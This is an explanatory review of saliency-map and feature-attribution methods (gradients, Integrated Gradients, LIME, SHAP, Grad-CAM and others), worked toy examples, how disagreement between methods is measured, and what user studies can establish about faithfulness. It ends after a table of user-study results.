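# Ranking saliency maps and other post-hoc explanations without human ground truth

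## What a saliency map is and how the main methods compute one

A saliency map is an image that marks which parts of an input influenced a machine learning model's output. When a model labels a photograph "dog", the map might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the lawn behind it. Developers use these maps to find faults in their models, and some researchers want to show them to people who act on predictions, such as eye specialists grading retinal scans. There are many methods for making the maps, and they often produce different maps for the same prediction. For most models nobody has a correct map to check them against, so researchers have proposed ranking the methods with scores computed without human judges. Researchers disagree about how far to trust those rankings.

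The models being explained are mostly classifiers. An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a numerical score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually converts the scores to probabilities, but many explanation methods use the score before that conversion. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall.

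A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards without changing the model. A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, a number for its importance, called its attribution. The map is a list of attributions, and its appearance depends on how the software draws it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warn in *SmoothGrad* that the picture may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps a few extreme values.

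### Eight methods

Write f for the score of the class of interest, x for the input and xᵢ for its i-th feature. The simplest method is the **gradient**:

∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by comparison with a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They used the gradient's absolute value and, for colour images, took the largest value across the three channels. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

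**Gradient times input** multiplies that slope by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the total. But Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0. The map will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

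Their own method, **SmoothGrad**, deals with noise. Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. So they add random noise ε to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this n times and take the average:

(1/n) · Σ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

They saw little further change beyond about 50 repetitions. Even this formula has two versions. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write it with absolute values inside the average and note that the result is then no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

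Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed **Integrated Gradients** to repair a different weakness. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, because the score has levelled off at the current input. Their remedy starts from a reference input x′, for images typically a black one. It follows a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

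(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. A single step at x with a reference of zero gives gradient times input.

**Occlusion** needs no gradients. It covers part of the input and records the drop in the output:

f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs to test whether their classifier was recognising the object or its surroundings. When the square covered the dog's face in a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell steeply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

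**LIME** covers many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of them, and record the model's output for each altered image z. They then fit a simple linear model g to those outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to altered images that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises a g with too many terms. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

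**SHAP** borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the M features as the players. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The attribution of feature i is

Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!

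The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. It equals the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed v, this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the attributions account for the whole output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software has to sample. One of Lundberg and Lee's sampling schemes is LIME with particular weights and no penalty.

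**Grad-CAM** looks inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, the feature maps Aᵏ, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and compute

ReLU(Σ αₖ · Aᵏ)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Grad-CAM uses it to show only the regions that push the score up. The networks in the Grad-CAM paper had 14 by 14 grids, so a map stretched over a photograph is blurry and has no pixel-level detail.

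### One prediction, three maps

A model small enough to work by hand is enough to make these methods disagree. Take three features and the score

f(a, b, c) = 4·min(a, 1) + b² + 5c

at the input a = 2, b = 1.5, c = 0.2. The terms come to 4, 2.25 and 1, so f = 7.25.

| Method | a | b | c | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 3 | 5 | c |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | b |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | a |
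| Setting each feature to zero in turn | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | a |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and it is largest for c. Adding 0.01 to c raises the score by 0.05, more than the same change to a or b would. But c is only 0.2, so setting it to zero lowers the score by only 1 point. The term 4·min(a, 1) increases until a reaches 1 and is flat after that, so at a = 2 a small change has no effect, while setting a to zero lowers the score by 4 points.

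Gradient times input extends the current slope in a straight line back to zero. The line is too steep for b, because b² flattens as b shrinks. As a result, b gets 4.5 points of credit, although removing it lowers the score by only 2.25. The line for a is flat, so a gets no credit. The attributions add up to 5.5, but the score is 7.25.

Integrated Gradients avoids both errors by sampling the slope along the whole path from (0, 0, 0) to the input. For a, the slope is 4 over the first half of the path, where a is below 1, and 0 over the second half. The average slope of 2, times the distance of 2, gives 4. For b, the slope rises evenly from 0 to 3, which averages 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same flat stretch to argue against plain gradients; their example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), equals min(x, 1). The sharp corner at 1 doesn't cause a problem for the integral. Lundstrom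 and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, showed that the attributions for networks with such corners coincide with those for smooth approximations of them.

SmoothGrad still gives (0, 3, 5) when the noise is small. With a noise standard deviation of 1, some samples land where a is below 1, which raises a's attribution to about 0.6. LIME and Shapley values both give (4, 2.25, 1) if zero stands for a missing feature and LIME may use all three features. Grad-CAM does not apply because this model has no convolutional layers.

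The agreement on (4, 2.25, 1) arises because each feature in that example acts alone. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two features interact, with the score min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3) and zero as the reference. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the score because it is the smaller value. The Shapley value gives each feature half a point. Setting each feature to zero in turn gives each a full point, for a total of 2 when the score is only 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value "somewhat subjective".

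### The reference value

Most classifiers cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so a method that "removes" a feature has to replace it with something else, called the reference value. The choice of reference value can determine the result.

If the reference value of a in the example moves from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, a's attribution drops from 4 to 0. The term 4·min(a, 1) is 4 at both a = 1 and a = 2, so replacing a with its reference value no longer changes the score. Integrated Gradients gives the same attribution because the path from 1 to 2 lies entirely on the flat stretch. The map becomes (0, 2.25, 1), with b as the top feature, even though the model and the input are the same as before. Completeness still holds because the attributions add up to 3.25, which is 7.25 minus the score of 4 at the new reference.

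No rule settles which reference to use for images. Common options are black, the dataset mean, a blurred copy of the picture, and samples from the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a reference that scores near zero and carries no signal. They recommend black, but concede that an image of pure noise also qualifies. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels are themselves features. A black reference also brings back the black ball problem, because any pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero however much the model relies on it.

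SHAP's definition averages over the values a missing feature could take, which seems to avoid the choice. But Lundberg and Lee state that filling in the mean is only an approximation, and that it assumes the features are independent and the model is linear. In the toy model, this approximation can change the attribution substantially. Suppose a is 0 in half the data and 2 in the other half, independently of b and c. The term 4·min(a, 1) averages 2 points over the data and equals 4 when a = 2, so the attribution is 2. If we instead fill in the mean of a, which is 1, the term is already 4, so the attribution is 0.

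### Three things called ground truth

Checking a saliency map requires a "ground truth" to compare it with, and researchers use that phrase for at least three different things: what people think matters, what generated the label, and what the model uses. These coincide in easy cases, but Ribeiro and colleagues built a case where they differ. They trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

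Faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on the input in question. The model here uses the snow, so a faithful map highlights the snow and ignores the animal. People asked to mark the important pixels would presumably outline the animal, perhaps its muzzle and ears, and their markings are the human ground truth. The faithful map disagrees with those markings, and also with the cause of the label, which is the animal's species.

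Milder versions occur in ordinary models. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. A test that counts only attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly as correct would score the highlighted leaf as an error, even though the classifier may well have relied on it.

What a model uses is normally unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow because they had planted it. For a model trained on natural data, finding out would mean removing parts of the input and measuring how the score changes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, explain that this is hard because the fill-in can leave artefacts or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. They therefore build artificial data from which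 they can remove a part cleanly, and define that part's true importance as f(x) minus f(x without that part).

That definition is reasonable, but it favors removal over small changes as the test of importance. With zero as the fill-in, the correct scores for the three-feature model would be (4, 2.25, 1), and the gradient's (0, 3, 5) would be wrong even though they are the exact slopes. Even with the entire formula known, which feature is most important depends on whether "uses" refers to small changes or to removal, and on what replaces the removed feature. A claim that one map is more faithful than another is incomplete unless it specifies these choices.

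### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map can also be convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and insist on keeping it separate from faithfulness. They worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, may take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but wrong explanation may leave the judge worse off than one that looks like nonsense.

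They go further and argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because someone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. The argument does not apply to a model deliberately built so that the right explanation is known, like the wolf classifier, but it is hard to rebut for an ordinary deep network. Yet people have judged saliency maps this way. Having no ground truth, Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with its rivals by looking at 200 images and asking, among other things, whether the highlights stayed on the object. By that standard, SmoothGrad was consistently better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. But the standard measures plausibility, and they acknowledge that the speckle in a raw gradient map might be a faithful description, and that pixels scattered seemingly at random might be central to the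 network's decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They argue that any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be an input where the two diverge. They call for degrees of faithfulness, which may vary across models, tasks and regions of inputs. Ranking methods requires such degrees, and they have to be measured without seeing the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several such measurements for language models, describes them all as proxies. They rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and the conclusions drawn from them can change with the task and the model.

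## How disagreement between maps is measured and how large it is

Comparing two maps is easier than deciding whether either is faithful, because the comparison doesn't require a correct map. It does require deciding which differences count. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies which differences they would count. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

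Most of them looked at the top five to ten features and saw a conflict when two methods chose different ones. Many also cared about the order of those features and the signs of their attributions. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Some checked particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. But 24 of the 25 thought the attribution values could not be compared across methods, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output.

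### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only each explanation's top k features, the k with the largest attributions regardless of sign. The other two use any set of n features that the user selects.

The earlier three-feature model can illustrate all six. Its attributions for a, b and c were (0, 3, 5) for the gradient, (0, 4.5, 1) for gradient times input and (4, 2.25, 1) for Integrated Gradients (IG). With k = 2, the measures give:

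| Measure | Definition | Gradient and IG | Gradient and gradient times input | Gradient times input and IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k sets, divided by k | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same rank in both | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign in both | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
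| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same rank and sign | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The gradient orders the features c, b, a, and Integrated Gradients orders them a, b, c. The differences in rank are 2, 0 and 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6·8/24 = −1, the lowest possible value. Yet these two methods have the highest rank agreement of the three pairs, because both put b second and rank agreement doesn't penalize the reversal of a and c. The gradient and gradient times input have the same top two features in swapped order, so they have full feature agreement and no rank agreement.

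The values are also hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. Two random orderings of n features share k/n of their top k on average, and their expected rank agreement is 1/n. On one of their datasets, Krishna and colleagues use k = 5 with only seven features. Random orderings would then have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two orderings can score below 0.6. They count anything under 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, so on that dataset two methods could score just below the threshold and agree no more than random orderings would.

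### Tables and text

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, the SHAP sampling scheme equivalent to LIME with particular weights. They used four datasets. COMPAS has seven columns about criminal defendants, which the models use to predict a commercial tool's rating of the risk of reoffending. German Credit has 20 columns about loan applicants. AG_News contains news sentences to sort by topic. The fourth is 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012.

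The 2022 preprint by Krishna and colleagues gives the number of predictive models as eight. The 2024 published version gives six, which matches the models it describes: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network for the tables, a recurrent network for the text, and the image classifier ResNet-18. For methods that rely on sampling, the researchers generally raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

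For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed with both in the second. The first pair measures the slope of the score with respect to each feature, while the second measures each feature's contribution to the score.

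Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreement is of this kind. A gradient and a KernelSHAP attribution are different quantities, so it would be strange if they matched. In their view, a disagreement is informative only when the methods share things such as the baseline and the perturbation distribution, and they recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output over the same features. The three-feature model supports their objection, since its conflicting rankings were all correct. But the objection does little to help a data scientist who has been reading every method's output as "the important features", as Krishna's interviewees did.

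Disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because complex models are harder to approximate, so explanations can be wrong in more ways. They also tested two wider datasets, the larger with 128 columns. Disagreement did not change dramatically overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the 128-column dataset.

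Explanation methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. With k = 11, about a quarter of an average AG_News sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance would give about 0.02 for sentences of that length, so even these low values may reflect some common signal. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

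Rank agreement is also strict, because a word ranked fourth by one method and fifth by another counts as a complete miss. Agreement on COMPAS rose when Krishna and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses.

### Pixels and regions

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which assign one attribution to each superpixel, or patch of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which assign one to each pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods disagreed about as strongly. Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement could vary significantly with the granularity of the image representation.

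The comparison can't isolate the effect of granularity because the methods changed too. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, and here they hid the same superpixels. The methods' similarity probably doesn't fully explain their 0.90 correlation, since KernelSHAP's average correlation with the other five methods, including LIME, was only 0.113 on the news sentences. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on COMPAS, where every method scored the same seven columns, so scoring individual pixels can't account for all of their disagreement.

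Even so, pixel noise alone could produce a correlation near zero. Suppose each pixel's attribution is a regional value that both maps share, plus noise that is independent across pixels and maps. If the noise has 999 times the variance of the shared value, the pixel correlation is 1/(1 + 999) = 0.001. Averaging both maps over regions of 9,000 pixels, each a little under a fifth of a 224 by 224 image, divides the noise variance by 9,000 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 999/9000) = 0.90. The same two maps can therefore produce both published figures. Real noise is unlikely to be fully independent from pixel to pixel, so this example shows only what is possible. Averaging the gradient maps over the superpixels used for LIME would test the explanation directly.

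Two maps can also agree on the magnitude of every attribution and still be uncorrelated because their signs differ. If four neighbouring pixels have attributions of 3, −3, 3, −3 in one map and 3, 3, −3, −3 in another, the correlation is zero, but software that draws absolute values would show identical pictures.

Two maps can have a pixel correlation as low as 0.001 whether or not they would lead a viewer to different conclusions. If both are bright over the dog's face and differ only in speckle, a person will draw the same conclusion from either, but if one highlights the face and the other the lawn, the two maps will suggest incompatible beliefs about the model.

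Brain scans provide some evidence that disagreement between maps can be harmless. In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, the maps from several gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, looked similar. LIME and occlusion gave coarser maps, and these differed at the level of anatomical regions. A clinician would presumably care more about that difference, since it changes which part of the brain the model appears to have used.

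*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compared explanation methods for text on single tokens (words or pieces of words) and on whole phrases, and found that they agreed more on phrases. One recurring cause of the token-level disagreement was a method that consistently picked the determiner of a noun phrase where others picked the noun. If one map marks "the" and another marks "dog", a token-by-token measure counts a disagreement that few readers would care about.

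Coarse maps can make agreement look better than it is. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) correlated maps of the same image across different models and found higher correlations for Grad-CAM than for LIME. It suggests that Grad-CAM's maps may correlate more because they are blurry, which gives large areas nearly equal values. The other possible explanation is that LIME is noisier.

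### The choice of measure

Measured agreement also depends on choices other than granularity. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that agreement on text varies with the number of top tokens compared (k), and proposed setting k separately for each sentence, according to where its attributions peak.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) objects to rank correlation altogether. For example, a person would call the attributions (0.90, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.88, 0.01, 0.02) the same explanation, but their Spearman's correlation is only 0.5 because the last two features have swapped places. Pearson's correlation, which uses the attributions instead of their ranks, is almost exactly 1. On the text models in that paper, Pearson's correlation gave consistently higher agreement. It is also unaffected by the overall scale of the attributions,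 which addresses part of the interviewees' complaint that the numbers aren't comparable. However, one very large shared attribution can dominate it and may conceal real differences among the remaining features.

The measures can even reverse which methods look closest. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compared three methods on 200 small greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels:

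| Pair | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.63 | 0.275 |
| Integrated Gradients and SHAP | 0.37 | 0.343 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.22 | 0.171 |

Integrated Gradients is closest to LIME by rank correlation but closest to SHAP by overlap of the brightest pixels. Every pair of methods shares more of those pixels than the roughly 10% expected by chance, but even the most similar pair shares only about a third, so someone looking for the few most important pixels would get mostly different ones from any two of these methods.

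A single method can also produce different maps under different settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that changing only the size of the grey square in occlusion can move the focus of the map. Comparisons between methods usually fix such settings once, so some of the apparent difference between two methods may come from their default settings.

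### Recent measurements on medical images, transformers and language models

Two medical studies from 2026 measured agreement between whole regions by turning each map into a mask of highlighted pixels and calculating how much the masks overlapped.

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) applied five methods to three convolutional networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. He compared pairs of maps using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two highlighted areas. It ranged from 0.52, between Grad-CAM and a version of LIME that divides the image into a square grid, to 0.71, between Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) and a version of LIME averaged over several segmentations. It was 0.68 between SHAP and Grad-CAM++. How much agreement these figures show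 depends on how much of the image each map highlights, since two random masks that each cover half the image would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.5.

Costa da Silva takes the higher values as evidence that the maps show features the model relies on. Agreement between methods built on different principles is some evidence of that, but such methods can also share a fault. If several methods use the same reference value, for instance, they can all miss the same feature.

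*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on images of malaria parasites in blood. The mean overlap between pairs of maps, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.58. Each map kept its highest quarter of pixels, so this overlap means that two maps shared roughly three quarters of their highlighted pixels. Random maps would score about 0.14. However, the images were crops around individual detections, and any methods that favour the middle of the picture would tend to agree on such crops.

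In this pilot study, the models identified the parasite species correctly in 73.8% of cases when none of the three maps matched the annotated parasite, and in 89.5% when all three did. Bitew and colleagues counted a method as supporting a prediction when its map overlapped sufficiently with the human annotation. The trend therefore concerns agreement with human ground truth, although they describe it in the abstract as an effect of agreement among methods. It doesn't establish that conflicting maps indicate a wrong diagnosis.

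Direct comparisons between maps are harder to find for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information among them through weights called attention. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that on breast MRI scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM gave noticeably different maps from Gradient Attention Rollout, a method based on attention weights. The two methods had similar overall scores for faithfulness, so those scores would not have helped a radiologist choose between the maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic scores of 13 methods on eight image models and found that rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

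The evidence for language models is more indirect. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), language models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each answer. The researchers scored each explanation by how closely the attributions behind it matched those behind the answer, once using LIME and once using a version of Integrated Gradients. They then checked whether the same explanations scored higher with both methods.

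Across 10,880 questions, LIME and Integrated Gradients chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. This is about what chance would produce, since two random orderings of five explanations would have the same favourite one time in five and share, on average, three fifths of their top three. On these figures, knowing LIME's preferences doesn't help predict those of Integrated Gradients, though the paper describes the agreement as moderate. In the paper's training experiments, models trained to score better under one method also improved mostly under that method and hardly at all under the other.

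### How practitioners choose between conflicting maps

Krishna and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey. The preprint reports 24 participants and the published version 25, of whom 13 were academics and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, so the survey sample is not independent of the interview sample. Each participant saw five pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS neural network and said which explanation in each pair they would rely on.

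In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure is weak evidence of how often disagreement occurs, because the researchers picked the examples. The main text says they chose examples with high disagreement, but an appendix says they chose those with the highest rank correlation, which would mean low disagreement. One of these descriptions is presumably a mistake.

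When the explanations disagreed, participants answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared, compared with 7% for gradient times input. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and some participants trusted the newer paper. In almost as many, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. Participants could give any of these reasons without checking what the model did with the defendant in question.

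The survey then asked about everyday work. Of the 19 participants who answered, 14 had encountered conflicting explanations. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and one of them hoped that researchers would provide guidance. Krishna and colleagues report these 12 people as the 86% who used ad hoc heuristics or were unsure what to do, which is a large share of a very small group. The remaining two said they would try to measure which explanation was more faithful.

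## Why user studies are costly and what they can decide

Researchers can compare conflicting maps with a user study, in which many people work with the maps under controlled conditions, instead of relying on personal rules of thumb, but they seldom do. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. Of these papers, 22% included a test on people and 33% offered only individual examples. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, which is about 5% of all the papers. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites this survey as finding user studies in one in seven papers, but the original count is about one in five.

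### Four questions for participants

What a user study can decide depends on what people are asked to do. One way to check whether a question tests faithfulness is to consider how well a control map could score. A control map is made without using the model, such as the output of an edge filter. If a control map can score well, a good score doesn't show that a map reflects the model.

| Question | Typical task | Can a control map do well? |
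|---|---|---|
| Which map do you prefer? | Choose the clearest of several heatmaps | Yes, if it outlines the object |
| Does the map mark what you would mark? | Rank maps by their match with your own drawing | Yes, if it outlines the object |
| What will the model output? | Study some maps, then predict the model's answers on new images without maps | Only if the model happens to use what the map marks |
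| What is the right decision? | Accept or reject the model's label with the map in view | Yes, if it draws attention to a useful part of the image |

The question participants are asked can change how the same methods rank. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) asked three questions about nine methods, using participants who knew machine learning but had never worked on explanations. When participants had to pick the true class's map out of four, Grad-CAM came first with 43.9% correct. FullGrad, a gradient method that also uses the network's bias terms, came second to last with 23.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When participants rated how consistently a method marked the same parts of a bird across photographs, FullGrad came first and Grad-CAM last. The third question, whether the maps justified a wrong prediction, produced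 another order, but it means little because all nine averages lay between 3.11 and 3.38 on a five-point scale and each survey had only 20 to 25 responses.

### Preference and human markings

Preference studies are the simplest to run. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw four heatmaps of an image beside its correct label and chose the one or two that were "clearest and most accurate". They could judge clarity, but they didn't know enough about the model to judge accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students each looked at 60 gradient maps from three versions of a model. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A high rating means that a map seemed sufficient to someone who didn't know what the model had used.

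In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict people's ratings and used it to steer RISE, a method that tries random masks and keeps those with a high class score. When they selected masks by predicted rating alone, the maps began to highlight invented regions and leave out others.

Other researchers ask people to mark the image first. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants drew around the parts of an artwork that belonged to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked the maps from seven methods by how well they matched the drawing.

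Neither question tests faithfulness. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, people will probably prefer a map of the animal (map B) to the faithful map of the snow (map A). Their answers would be the same even if map B came from an animal detector run without the classifier. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the same argument about a map centred on a cross in the picture. The model did rely on the cross, but a user would still call the map bad.

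The argument also applies to scores that compare maps with stored annotations. These scores don't need human judges, but they still use human annotations as ground truth. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside a box someone drew around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the box and the highlighted region, divided by the total area they cover.

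Suppose a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow around them, and a wolf photograph is divided into 100 patches, with snow in 40 and the box around the wolf covering 30 others. Map A marks exactly the snow, so it misses in the pointing game and has an IoU of 0. Map B marks 24 of the 30 patches in the box and nothing else, so it scores a hit and an IoU of 24/30 = 0.8. If the classifier is then retrained on balanced photographs until it uses the animal, map B becomes the faithful one, but both maps keep their scores because the box hasn't moved. Both metrics rank B above A for both models, even though A is more faithful to the first. Rawal and colleagues object to fixed "correct" regions because a measure of explanation quality should be able to change when the model does.

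*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the pointing game as a systematic version of what early researchers did by eye, and warns of confirmation bias in both. It still considers looking at maps useful for debugging. If the map for a photo of a wolf highlights the snow, the developer has a reason to test the classifier on wolves without snow.

Gaze data have the same limitation. *There is More to Attention* (2025) compared maps with human attention on 1,000 images, using mouse pointing as a stand-in for gaze. It treats these comparisons as a test of plausibility and measures correctness separately.

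For text, *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses using human explanations as ground truth and gives the example of a Yelp review containing "used to be my favorite". A reader knows that "used to be" turns the praise into a complaint and will like a map that shows this. But a crude model might react only to "favorite" and call the review positive, and a faithful map would then have to mark "favorite" as positive. Sarpong and Commey point to ERASER, a benchmark in which people have marked the words that count as evidence. Methods that score well on automatic tests often miss those words. This could mean that the methods are wrong or that the models use other words, and the annotations don't show which.

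### Predicting the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps teach people how a model behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images, each with the model's prediction and a map, and then predicted the model's output on seven new images. Each person saw maps from only one method. One group saw no maps, and another saw a control map computed from the image alone. A method's utility is its group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, so a utility above 1 means the maps helped.

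Participants could not see the maps during the tests because the maps could have given away the model's answers. If a method lit up the top left corner for "wolf" and the top right for "husky", anyone who saw the maps would predict the model's output perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks. The first used a husky and wolf classifier biased towards the background. Half the examples shown were ones it got wrong, so that knowing the animals wouldn't help. The second involved telling apart leaves from two plant families. The third used a standard classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

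| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

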